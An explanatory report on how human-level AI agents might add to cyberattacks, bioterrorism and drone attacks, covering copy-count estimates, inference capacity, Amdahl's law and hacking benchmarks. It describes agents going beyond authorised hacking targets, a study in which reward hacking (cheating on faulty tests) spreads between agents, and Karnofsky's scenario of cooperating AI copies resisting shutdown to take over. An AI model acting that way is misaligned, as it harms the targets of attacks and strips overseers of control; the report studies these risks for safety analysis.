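# What human-level AI agents could do in cyberattacks, bioterrorism and drone operation

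## Human-level agents and the three kinds of harm

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a command line or other software. A chatbot stops after answering a question, whereas an agent takes an instruction, tries something, reads the result and tries again until it finishes or runs out of budget. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) contrasts agents with tools such as hammers and toasters, which do nothing until a person uses them. Discussions of what capable agents might do, or help people do, often raise three kinds of harm: cyberattacks, biological weapons and drone attacks. Researchers call an ability a dangerous capability if someone could use it to cause severe harm, even if no one ever does.

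### What "human-level" means

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, set a workable standard for human-level AI in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on his blog Cold Takes in 2022. He describes a system that can do anything a person could do remotely from a computer, including programming, research, trading, correspondence and hiring other people. It has no body, so it can't do physical tasks itself. Karnofsky chose this standard because he thought arguments about AI danger relied too heavily on superintelligence, meaning abilities vastly beyond those of people. He wanted to show that AI systems with ordinary human skill would be enough to cause trouble if there were a great many of them.

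Training produces a set of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Many copies can run at once from the same weights (several hundred million, by Karnofsky's calculation), so there could be a great many human-level agents. Most leading developers keep their weights private and sell access. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run.

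No publicly available agent met Karnofsky's standard in late 2026, though on some tasks agents had gone well past it. OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported scores of 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, and 98% on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark. Agents did less well at ordinary office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models the regular tasks of their own employer, the research group Epoch AI, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The two best models, one of them GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covered a later round with six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and found that none met the standard for an employee.

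Results on freelance work are similar. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real commissions in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare each agent's work with what a paid professional delivered. In July 2026 the best agent, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. When the index came out less than a year earlier, the best score was 2.5%.

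The same data cast doubt on a popular measure of agents' ability, the time horizon. This is the length of task an agent can complete at a stated success rate, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The measure assumes that longer tasks are harder, which holds fairly well in programming, but on the freelance projects success did not fall as the human working time rose. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and code that would take a person hours, yet they could not transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a professional does quickly. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence on advanced AI, called such performance "jagged", according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

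Because agents' abilities are uneven, a low average score across all remote work can understate the danger. An agent that cannot transcribe music may still be very good at the few tasks an intruder needs. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that an AI need not surpass people at everything to be a threat. Scores can also overstate the danger, because test tasks are tidier than real ones. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three benchmarks of digital work in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* and concluded that even high scores would not imply the automation of a whole job, because the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. A real attack, like a real job, is a long series of steps that nobody has written out in advance.

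### How the three harms came together

A cyberattack breaks into or disrupts a computer system against the owner's will. Biological weapons use disease-causing organisms or toxins to injure or kill. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) defines drones as unmanned aerial robots, with or without the ability to make decisions on their own. The grouping of these three harms also began with that paper.

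That study grew out of a workshop at the University of Oxford in February 2017. Its 26 authors divided the subject into digital security, which included hacking; physical security, which included drones; and political security, which included surveillance and propaganda. Biology had no category of its own, though the study mentioned the dispute among biologists over publishing risky research as a model for how AI researchers might discuss openness.

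The 2018 paper's account of why AI matters to attackers has lasted better than its headings. It called a system efficient if it completes a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and scalable if more computing power or more copies let it complete many more instances of the task. It predicted that these two properties, and the ease with which software spreads, would expand familiar threats by letting more people attack, letting each of them attack more often, and making it worthwhile to attack targets that previously weren't worth the effort. Its main example was fraudulent email. A message written for one victim works better than a generic one but takes skilled labour, so criminals have had to choose between quality and quantity. Automation weakens that trade-off. When the paper was written, its authors knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI.

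By 2023 the list included biology. Hendrycks and colleagues cover all three harms but sort risks by cause, placing bioterrorism under malicious use, and cyberwarfare and autonomous weapons, including drone swarms, under the pressures of a military race. They base their case for including biology on an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology needed to create new pathogens. They take the risk to be proportional to that number and expect AI assistants to raise the number by orders of magnitude. The argument is weak in moving from knowledge to ability, because the estimate counts people who already have access to the technology, and an AI assistant does not provide a laboratory.

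In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin assessed eight weapons technologies that AI might enhance. He rated bioweapons and cyberattacks as near-term dangers because they depend largely on software, can do great damage and face falling barriers to their spread. He rated autonomous drones as an intermediate danger. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, focused on particular abilities rather than kinds of weapon, and proposed six that could deserve preparation and commitments before they arrive. AI developers take a similar approach when they set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model.

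Recent accounts cover the three kinds of harm together. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations, biological misuse and conventional weapons. The weapons category was new, as The Next Web noted in *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, and it included freelance work in Russia on a swarm of autonomous attack drones. Lee's *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* (2026) groups bioterrorism, cyberattacks and weapons with disinformation.

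Disinformation and surveillance have been on lists of harms from AI as long as hacking has. The narrower set of cyberattacks, bioterrorism and drone operation recurs because each could let a small group do severe and fairly direct damage, and because a shortage of skilled people has been one of the things holding such groups back. A human-level agent could ease that shortage, but how much this helps an attacker depends on what else the attacker lacks.

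### What a keyboard can reach

A human-level agent would need very little else to carry out a cyberattack. The target is a computer, the tools are programs, and an attacker can rent servers and register web addresses online. The attack may still cause physical damage. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a Russian military unit's 2015 intrusion into Ukraine's power grid, which left more than 200,000 people without electricity for several hours.

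Biological weapons are a mixed case. Reading, planning and advising on a failed experiment can all be done on a computer, but producing the organisms takes a laboratory, materials and someone who can work with them. That person needs some tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and that is hard to pass on in writing. According to a 2025 report cited by Lee from RAND, an American research organisation, turning AI-generated knowledge into a working weapon would still take specialised expertise and physical laboratory work. The International AI Safety Report's experts were less definite, judging that AI can lower some barriers, for instance by helping to troubleshoot experiments, but that practical obstacles leave the effect on real-world risk very uncertain, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.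 Both views are hard to reconcile with Martin's description of bioweapons as a danger because of their software.

An AI agent can fly a drone, but somebody must still obtain the aircraft. Brundage and colleagues point out that an attacker also needs a dangerous payload, and that developed countries have long restricted explosive materials with reasonable success. The software was already easy to get in 2018, when much of what an autonomous drone needs was free to download. Drone attacks are therefore harder to scale up than hacking, because each additional drone costs about as much as the first, even though copying the software costs little. Brundage and colleagues think AI might coordinate drones in ways that no number of people could, since no human team could realistically choose a flight path for every drone in a large swarm.

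To act in the physical world, an agent might recruit human allies or operate robots remotely, as the Cold Takes post notes. Bengio adds that criminals might carry out well-paid tasks without knowing that an AI was paying them. This is possible in principle, but the agent would have to find, pay and instruct each human helper, who might lack the tacit knowledge the job demands or become suspicious and call the police.

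### Capability, intent and safeguards

Arguments about AI danger often run together what a system is able to do, whether the system or its user would do it, and whether safeguards would stop it. Bengio pulls these apart in a short poll for experts. He asks for the probability of four statements:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
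- B: given A, someone will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone will instruct it in ways that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, so that it pursues harmful goals of its own.
- D: given A and either B or C, existing defences will protect us.

The overall risk is then approximately

P(A) × (1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))) × (1 − P(D)).

The middle factor is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming for simplicity that they are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that A has a probability of 0.8, B of 0.5 and C of 0.2. The middle factor is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.6. If defences hold nine times in ten, the risk is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.1, or about 5%. If they hold only half the time, the risk is 24%, even though the AI's capabilities are the same.

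Bengio's poll concerns superhuman systems, but the risk from human-level ones can be broken down in the same way. Because the terms multiply, a system that lacks the ability to cause harm poses close to zero risk. If it has the ability, the risk also depends on the other terms. The research on dangerous capabilities discussed below covers only the capability term.

Actual systems show that harmful intent and ability don't always occur together. In 2023 someone set up an agent called ChaosGPT and instructed it to "destroy humanity". Hendrycks and colleagues recount that it compiled research on nuclear weapons and posted some tweets, but lacked the ability to carry out its instructions. GPT-6 Astra is closer to the opposite case. OpenAI tested whether its models would go beyond their authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when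 it ran without the safeguards of the public product. Astra never did so, despite its perfect score on the hacking benchmark. A single test cannot establish how a model will behave everywhere, and a model that stays within its instructions does not protect against a user who gives it harmful ones.

Safeguards can also hide what a model is capable of. Only one of the cases Anthropic describes involved its strongest models, and that was an attempt to extract a model's abilities to train another model. Anthropic notes that its strongest models have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to perform harmful cyber tasks, so we can infer little from their near absence from these cases about what they could do without that protection. The developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor how people use it, and anyone with the weights can try to train the refusals away.

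### Uplift and autonomous action

An AI can add to harm by making people better at causing it or by doing the work itself. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with other resources, usually the internet alone. Anthropic uses the word slightly differently, to mean how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, and looks at speed, scale and depth. Both definitions compare results with and without AI, so if a novice produces a correct plan with a chatbot, there is no uplift if a novice with a search engine would have produced it too.

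Autonomous action means that the agent carries out most of the steps without a person directing each one, though a person may still choose the goal. Autonomy changes what limits the harm, because uplift requires a willing person for every attack, while an autonomous agent needs one only for the first instruction, or perhaps not at all.

What AI agents can do in hacking has changed quickly. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report's experts distinguished assisting with an attack from executing one, and judged that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without people, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. Agents lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. By September, Anthropic was reporting that AI had directly executed or orchestrated most of the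 cyber operations it described, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic had picked its most notable cases, so that share may not be typical of all misuse, but the cases show that the February judgement no longer describes what agents can do. Nothing comparable has happened in biology, where the open question is still mainly how much AI would help a human attacker.

### Kinds of evidence

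No single method covers all of this. Researchers can use argument and arithmetic to work out what would follow if human-level agents existed in large numbers, but the conclusions are only as reliable as the assumptions. Tests of agents measure ability under known conditions. For hacking, researchers often use a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks, and some also test for self-replication, in which an agent sets up a working copy of itself on another machine. Such tests may overstate ability if the simulated network has no defenders, or understate it if the testers give the agent poor tools.

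Real incidents prove that an attack is possible outside the laboratory. They involve a threat actor (the person, group or state that carries out an attack) or an AI system that carries one out itself. Investigators see only detected attacks, so incidents are a poor guide to how often agents succeed or fail.

The best way to measure uplift is a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people by chance to a group with the AI or a group without it, so that a difference in results beyond what chance would produce is due to the AI. Trials in biology use harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and they are slow enough that newer models may have appeared by the time the results do. Battlefield evidence shows what drones achieve against an enemy who is trying to stop them, though an army has supplies and trained crews that a small group would lack. Historical cases of terrorist groups and state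 programmes show which obstacles defeated people who had the intent and the money, and so whether more skilled labour would have helped them. Questions that none of this evidence can answer, mostly about future models, are left to expert judgement, which is more useful when the experts give probabilities that someone can later check.

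## The argument from copying and continuous work

A skilled person can do one thing at a time, needs sleep and takes years to train. Copies of a human-level agent could work day and night, and each extra copy would need only the computing power to run it. How much more dangerous this makes an agent than a person depends on how many copies the available computers can run and whether adding workers makes the task easier.

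### Karnofsky's calculation

Training an AI model takes far more computing power than running it, much as Microsoft spent far more on developing Windows than it costs to run Windows on one computer. Once training ends, the owner of the computers used for it can use them to run copies of the model. Karnofsky calculates how many copies in a Cold Takes post.

He took his numbers from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on "biological anchors", which estimated what it would cost to train and run a future AI able to transform the economy. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single step of arithmetic. Karnofsky assumed that the first human-level system would take 10³⁰ FLOP to train and that one copy would need 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run. The computing power spent on training would then be enough for

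10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

of running time. That is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky compares this workforce with some human ones. It would be more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population, which he put at about 5 billion.

Both inputs are very uncertain. Karnofsky's figure for the computing power needed to run each copy is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. His figure for training is about ten times the computing power she expected to be available in 2036, the year he imagined the system arriving. If each copy needed Cotra's central figure and the training figure stayed the same, the number of copies would fall to about 30 million. Karnofsky replies that her central assumptions, taken together, would give a higher total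 than his, because they also imply that training takes more computing power.

Karnofsky treats the 300 million as a starting point. Copies that did paid work could earn money to rent more hardware, which might bring their number into the billions, and others could look for ways to run more copies on the same machines. He needs numbers like these because he is arguing that AI could overpower all of humanity. Breaking into a company or building a weapon would take far fewer copies, so for the harms considered here the argument could hold even if his estimate were thousands of times too high.

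### Faster copies that learn together

In 2023 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt calculated a smaller number in a different way. He was forecasting what a large language model would be like in 2030, and began with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Language models read and write in tokens, which are fragments of about three-quarters of a word. GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train and needs 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP to produce one token, so the computation used to train it could have produced about 900 billion tokens. People think at roughly 380 words, or 500 tokens, a minute, so 900 billion tokens are about 3,400 years of thought for one person.

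Steinhardt then scaled this up to 2030, by which time he expected training compute to have grown about 33,000-fold. When developers divide compute efficiently between a bigger model and more data, the compute needed to run the model grows only as the square root of the compute used to train it. The ratio of training compute to running compute therefore also grows as the square root, or about 180-fold here. GPT-3 had been about four times too large for its training compute, so correcting for this multiplied the result by another four, to 2.5 million years. After allowing for a shortage of new training text, he settled on 1.8 million years of work, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. With Karnofsky's much larger training budget, the same method would yield about 18 million years, still far below Karnofsky's own figure.

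Steinhardt also expected each copy to work at about five times human speed, though he thought anything from half to twenty times human speed was plausible. At five times human speed, 1.8 million copies would finish their 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months. A person who works 2,000 hours a year puts in 400 hours in that time, so matching the copies' output would take about 39 million full-time workers. An operator who needed results sooner could run fewer but faster copies. Steinhardt calculated that the hardware that runs 125 copies could instead run a single copy 25 times as fast, though total output would fall to a fifth.

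Copies might also learn from one another in a way that people can't. If a million copies each learned something from a day's work, their developer could average the resulting changes to their weights and apply the average to every copy. Each copy would then benefit from more than 2,500 years of experience gained in one day. Steinhardt credits the argument to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Sharing what copies learn in this way would most benefit whoever controls the weights, since a customer who rents access to a model cannot normally combine what its copies have learned.

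Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a more dramatic version of the argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), which describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He writes that the resources used to train such a system could then run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. The number of copies is in line with the size of computer clusters projected for about 2027. The copies could work separately or together, and some could specialise in particular jobs. He asks readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to think ten times as fast as everyone else. He likens copies that simply follow instructions to a country of mercenaries, and worries that terrorists could use some of them. Much of the danger he describes comes from the system's skill, which is well beyond human level, so Karnofsky's post is a better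 guide to what numbers alone would add.

### How many agents current computers can run

The capacity to run agents has grown quickly since these forecasts began. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Epoch AI, November 2026) found that this capacity grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Raw arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how many agents a chip can run, because a chip writing text spends much of its time fetching data from memory (Epoch AI, *Is a compute crunch coming?*, 2026). For every token, it must read the model's weights and the record of the session so far, and agents build up very long records.

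The same analysis, from May, estimated how many tokens the Blackwell chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could produce if they all ran one large open-weight model. Those chips accounted for about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The estimate was 20 billion tokens a second in short exchanges, but only 500 million a second in sessions with records of 128,000 tokens, which are typical of long agent tasks. Epoch AI took 35 tokens a second as the slowest speed that users would accept. At that speed, the lower figure is enough for about 14 million agents writing at once.

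Much more hardware is coming. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many chips manufacturers could make from 2025 to 2027, given the projected supply of fast memory, and multiplied that by the number of agents each chip could run. With today's most capable models, agents running nonstop would supply the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. Since a week has 168 hours and a working week has 40, supplying those hours would take roughly 33 million to 167 million agents. A cheaper model would allow about 1.9 billion agents on the same hardware, which Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes as an upper bound. Delays in building data centres could leave some of these chips temporarily idle.

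Karnofsky's estimate of hundreds of millions therefore looks reasonable for the whole world's hardware, but he was estimating what one developer could run. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could run about 7 million "digital workers", counting only tasks that AI could already do. The 90% confidence interval was 400,000 to around 300 million.

The range is wide mainly because it is unclear how many tokens a day's work takes. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking for eight hours produces the equivalent of about 240,000, so the models' output would equal that of 80 million workers. But GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a programming task that took a person one hour, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Dividing OpenAI's computing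 power by an estimate of the human brain's gives only about 100,000 workers. Karnofsky's assumption about running costs gives about a million, so by this test his assumption was not too high.

Speed is uncertain for the same reason. Running more agents at once increases a system's total output but slows each agent, so an operator has to choose between more agents and faster ones. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) measured this trade-off by replaying real programming sessions. Wccftech reports Nvidia's figures from the benchmark as 61,400 simultaneous agents per megawatt for its GB300 system and 2,600 for the older H200.

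The benchmark's target speeds are 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second, based on services already on sale. By Steinhardt's measure, human thought runs at about 8 tokens a second. On that comparison, the commercial services of 2026 already wrote faster than his 2030 forecast of five times human speed, but they did not necessarily finish work that fast. At 60 tokens a second, an agent that needs 100,000 tokens for an hour's worth of human work finishes in 28 minutes, but one that needs a million takes more than four and a half hours. Newer models may need fewer tokens than GPT-5 did.

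No model has yet met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, so these estimates are not counts of human-level agents. They apply only to the kinds of work that agents can do.

### A week of work, and what has to wait

A hundred people who each work 40 hours a week put in 4,000 hours. On work that agents can do, a hundred copies running all week put in 16,800 hours. If they also work at five times human speed, they do 84,000 hours' worth of human work, as much as 2,100 people. Of this 21-fold gain per copy, a factor of 4.2 comes from working without a break and a factor of five from the assumption about speed, which is much less certain.

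The sum also assumes that the work never has to wait. Suppose a project would take one worker 100 days, and for 30 of those days the worker can only wait for a delivery, for somebody's reply or for an experiment to finish. However many copies share the other 70 days' work, the project still takes at least 30 days. It can never go more than about 3.3 times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If *w* is the share of the project that must wait and *N* copies divide the rest perfectly between them, the project goes faster by a factor of

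1 ÷ (*w* + (1 − *w*) ÷ *N*).

| Share that must wait | 10 copies | 100 copies | Unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 times faster | 50 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

When the waiting share is 30%, ten copies achieve most of what an unlimited number could. Faster copies run into the same limit, since thinking faster doesn't make a delivery arrive sooner. Amodei notes that the physical world or other software may respond too slowly for his geniuses to work at full speed. Steinhardt also lists the time and cost of experiments among the main obstacles to using a digital workforce.

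Copying should therefore help much more with hacking than with bioterrorism or drone operation, which depend on laboratories and aircraft. Software usually responds within seconds, although an intruder may have to wait days for an employee to open a message. Amodei calls AI's lack of a body the best counterargument to his own view. He answers that AI systems could take over existing machines such as self-driving cars, or speed up the development of robots, and that people already do a lot for others they have never met. These methods might let an agent complete a physical step, but the step would take just as long.

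Amdahl's law limits how quickly copies can finish one project, but not how many projects they can pursue at once. A thousand copies could attempt a thousand separate intrusions. No single intrusion would be faster, but an attacker who doesn't care which targets are breached needs only a few to succeed. Steinhardt predicted rapid, parallel attacks on large numbers of targets in hacking, where an agent can easily check whether an attempt has worked. A group with one laboratory can't spread its work in the same way, because copying its AI adviser doesn't add laboratory capacity.

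### When copies make the same mistakes

Long tasks also give an agent many chances to go wrong. If a task has 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the whole task in 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of its attempts. Running copies of the agent seems to be an easy remedy. If ten copies attempt the task independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.64¹⁰, or about 99%.

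An agent that notices its own errors does nearly as well alone. If it can tell when a step has failed and gets one more independent try, the success rate rises from 95% to 99.75% for each step, and to about 95% for the whole task. This may be why agents that could not recover from simple errors failed at long attacks.

Both sums assume that attempts are independent, but copies of one model have the same weights and will probably misunderstand the same things. If half of all targets have some feature that always defeats the model, and it succeeds 72% of the time on the other half, its average success rate is still 36%. But ten attempts on a randomly chosen target then raise the chance of success only to about 50%, and a thousand attempts do no better. In a real attack, a clumsy failure may also alert the defenders, and in biology nobody can tell from a written plan alone which of ten versions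 would work.

Agents that work together can also mislead one another. *My picture of the present in AI* describes very large runs in which AIs become convinced of something false, such as that a task is impossible. They also hand off work badly, and an agent may give a helper instructions that are too specific or assume it has information it has never seen. According to the same essay, AIs do best on projects that are huge but straightforward, and worst on those that need new ideas or complex methods that are hard to build up incrementally. Adding copies helps with the size of a project, but if one copy lacks an idea the project needs, the others may lack it too.

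In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Harvard Business School researcher Vaid (2026) measured the spread of reward hacking, a failure in which an agent cheats on a task to pass an automatic check. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six leading models. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass it. Vaid instructed them not to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made its program return the wrong answer that the faulty test expected.

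Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, each agent could open a shared record of its teammates' programs, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly kept other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated.

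Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheating in networks where honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, compared with 30% without warnings.

Agents that read the same record are not making independent attempts, so an attacker who relied on a hundred of them might receive a hundred reports of success for a job that none had done. The result also matters for agents that act against their users' wishes, because one agent's violation could persuade others that the rules don't apply. Vaid found some support for that explanation. Agents copied a cheat more often when the record marked it as accepted, and they often gave the acceptance as their reason.

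The 94% is specific to these experiments and is not a general rate of shared failure. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, about four-fifths of the agents were copies of a single model, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. An operator who mixed several models might therefore avoid some shared failures, though nobody has measured how closely the errors of copies match in an actual attack.

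### Cost, shutdown and defence

A common objection to the copying argument is that computing power costs too much and too few organisations own it. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. *The Epoch Brief* reports that about 72% of the computing power installed worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Computing power may also be getting scarcer relative to demand. In May, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year while capacity grew 3.4-fold, and it expected the cost of using the best models to rise.

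The usual reply is that any given level of ability soon becomes cheap. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the fall in price since 2023 at about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, which is faster than the price of electricity, batteries or DNA sequencing ever fell. In October 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, a programming task that takes an engineer an hour cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5, compared with the $50 to $100 the engineer might earn. At that price, a week's work for 100 people came to $4,000 to $40,000. If the trend continued, a year later the same work would cost about $300 to $3,000.

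Ownership of AI computing power is also less concentrated than the top companies' spending suggests. Much of it lies outside the leading laboratories, although Anthropic's and OpenAI's shares are growing. Epoch AI thinks some of the computing power outside these laboratories runs open-weight models. A criminal group that could not afford 100 million copies could still easily afford a hundred.

Another objection is that people can switch the servers off. Karnofsky accepts that this would hinder hostile AI systems, but thinks a large population of them would probably find a way to protect itself, especially if AI systems around the world were cooperating. He expects some warning signs before an attempted takeover, but compares it to civil wars and revolutions, in which people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success. This is the most speculative part of his argument.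 It assumes that the AI systems share a hostile goal and can coordinate, and he supports it with scenarios rather than evidence. Tests of self-replication cover one small part of the question.

The objection is strongest when the number of copies is largest. Hundreds of millions of copies need enormous data centres, with owners, power supplies and staff. A few hundred copies are easier to overlook, but Karnofsky's conclusion depends on overwhelming numbers. The problem is different if a person is directing the agents, because that person doesn't want to switch them off. The company providing the model can close the attacker's account, but not if the attacker is running an open-weight model.

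Defenders can run copies as well, and they have more money and hardware than any criminal group. Karnofsky calls this a reasonable objection to many frightening stories about AI, but he argues that a balance of power doesn't help if the AI systems on every side have goals unlike ours and are willing to work together, because then what matters is the total strength of AI against that of people. The balance of power may still matter a great deal in the more ordinary case, where AI systems do as their users ask and only some of the users are attackers. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability, so defenders with access to closed models have about half a year to find and repair weaknesses before anyone can download a comparable model. Its polls of US adults in June and September 2026 showed no detectable rise in the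 share who had experienced a cyber incident, although three months is a short time and a poll of individuals would miss most attacks on organisations.

Defenders also have to wait. Their copies might find a software flaw within minutes, but somebody still has to install the repair on every machine, and hospitals and factories often can't stop work to do it. Defences against diseases and drones are physical. A thousand copies might help design a vaccine or plan a city's air defences, but people would still have to test the vaccine and build the air defences before an attacker was ready.

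## Tests of hacking skill and self-replication

The ability to run many copies of an AI agent only matters if a single copy can do the job. Researchers can test this more directly in hacking than in biology or drone warfare, because they can build an entire target out of software and let an agent attack it without harming anyone. Their tests have grown from short puzzles into simulated company networks. Some researchers also test whether agents can replicate themselves.

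### From puzzles to cyber ranges

Early tests relied on capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles that security professionals solve for practice and in competitions. The designers hide a short piece of text, the flag, behind a weakness in a program or server, and a player who finds it scores a point. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, commissioned its own puzzles. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* explains that they were practical because AISI often had only a short time with a model before release, and a flag is easy to grade automatically.

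Puzzles no longer separate the best models well. The Decoder reports that every leading model has solved all of AISI's basic tasks since at least February 2026. On the expert tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. But Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, programs that turn a flaw into a working attack. This difference didn't show up on many of the benchmarks first used to compare the two models, because scores were already close to the maximum.

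A cyber range tests whether an agent can combine its skills. The agent usually starts with a foothold in a simulated network and must reach a goal, such as stealing data from a protected database. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, and an agent that stalls partway still earns credit for the milestones it reached, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). In the results that paper used, each model had five attempts and a budget of up to 100 million tokens. Researchers also report the share of attempts that reach the final goal, which is a stricter measure.

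Cyber ranges magnify small differences in skill because errors compound over a long chain of steps. An agent that gets each step right 85% of the time finishes a 20-step task in about 4% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes it in about 82%. Two models with similar puzzle scores can therefore differ greatly in what they can do to a network.

### AgentCyberRange

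AISI does not publish its ranges for others to run. In June 2026 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai released an open set of ranges. Their paper, *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), divides an attack into two parts and tests them separately.

In the first part, the agent receives the address of a website and looks for flaws it can exploit from outside. The 15 real web applications contain 110 flaws, of which 56 were already public, 18 were previously unknown and 36 were planted by the researchers. In the second part, the agent receives an entry point to a simulated company network and tries to take over as many machines as it can. The eight networks have 156 machines in total, of which 43 lie on a route through a network and 113 are decoys. An agent gets credit for a success only if software confirms it with evidence on the target.

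Six AI systems took the test, with a limit of 150 steps for each website, 500 for each network and two hours for either. The table gives the share of tasks they solved without hints, first averaged over three attempts and then as the share solved in at least one of the three.

| Model | Websites, average | Websites, any of three | Networks, average | Networks, any of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
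| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 28.2% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5% | 26.4% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 12.4% | 20.9% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.2% | 18.2% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 15.5% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 3.0% | 8.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

These figures help indicate how much copying a model would help. If GPT-5.5 had the same 31.7% chance on every network task and its attempts were independent, at least one of three attempts would succeed 68% of the time. The actual figure was 43.9%. For the websites, the same calculation gives 41%, compared with an actual 28.2%. Extra attempts clearly helped, but much less than they would if every target were equally hard. A model seems to fail almost every time on some targets.

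Success rose by up to 21.8 percentage points when the researchers told the agents which pages of a website had flaws, so finding a flaw was often harder than exploiting it. GPT-5.5 detected 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page but only 11% of those six away. A map of the internal network helped several agents very little. With the fullest hints, GPT-5.5 reached success rates of 33.0% on websites and 46.3% on networks.

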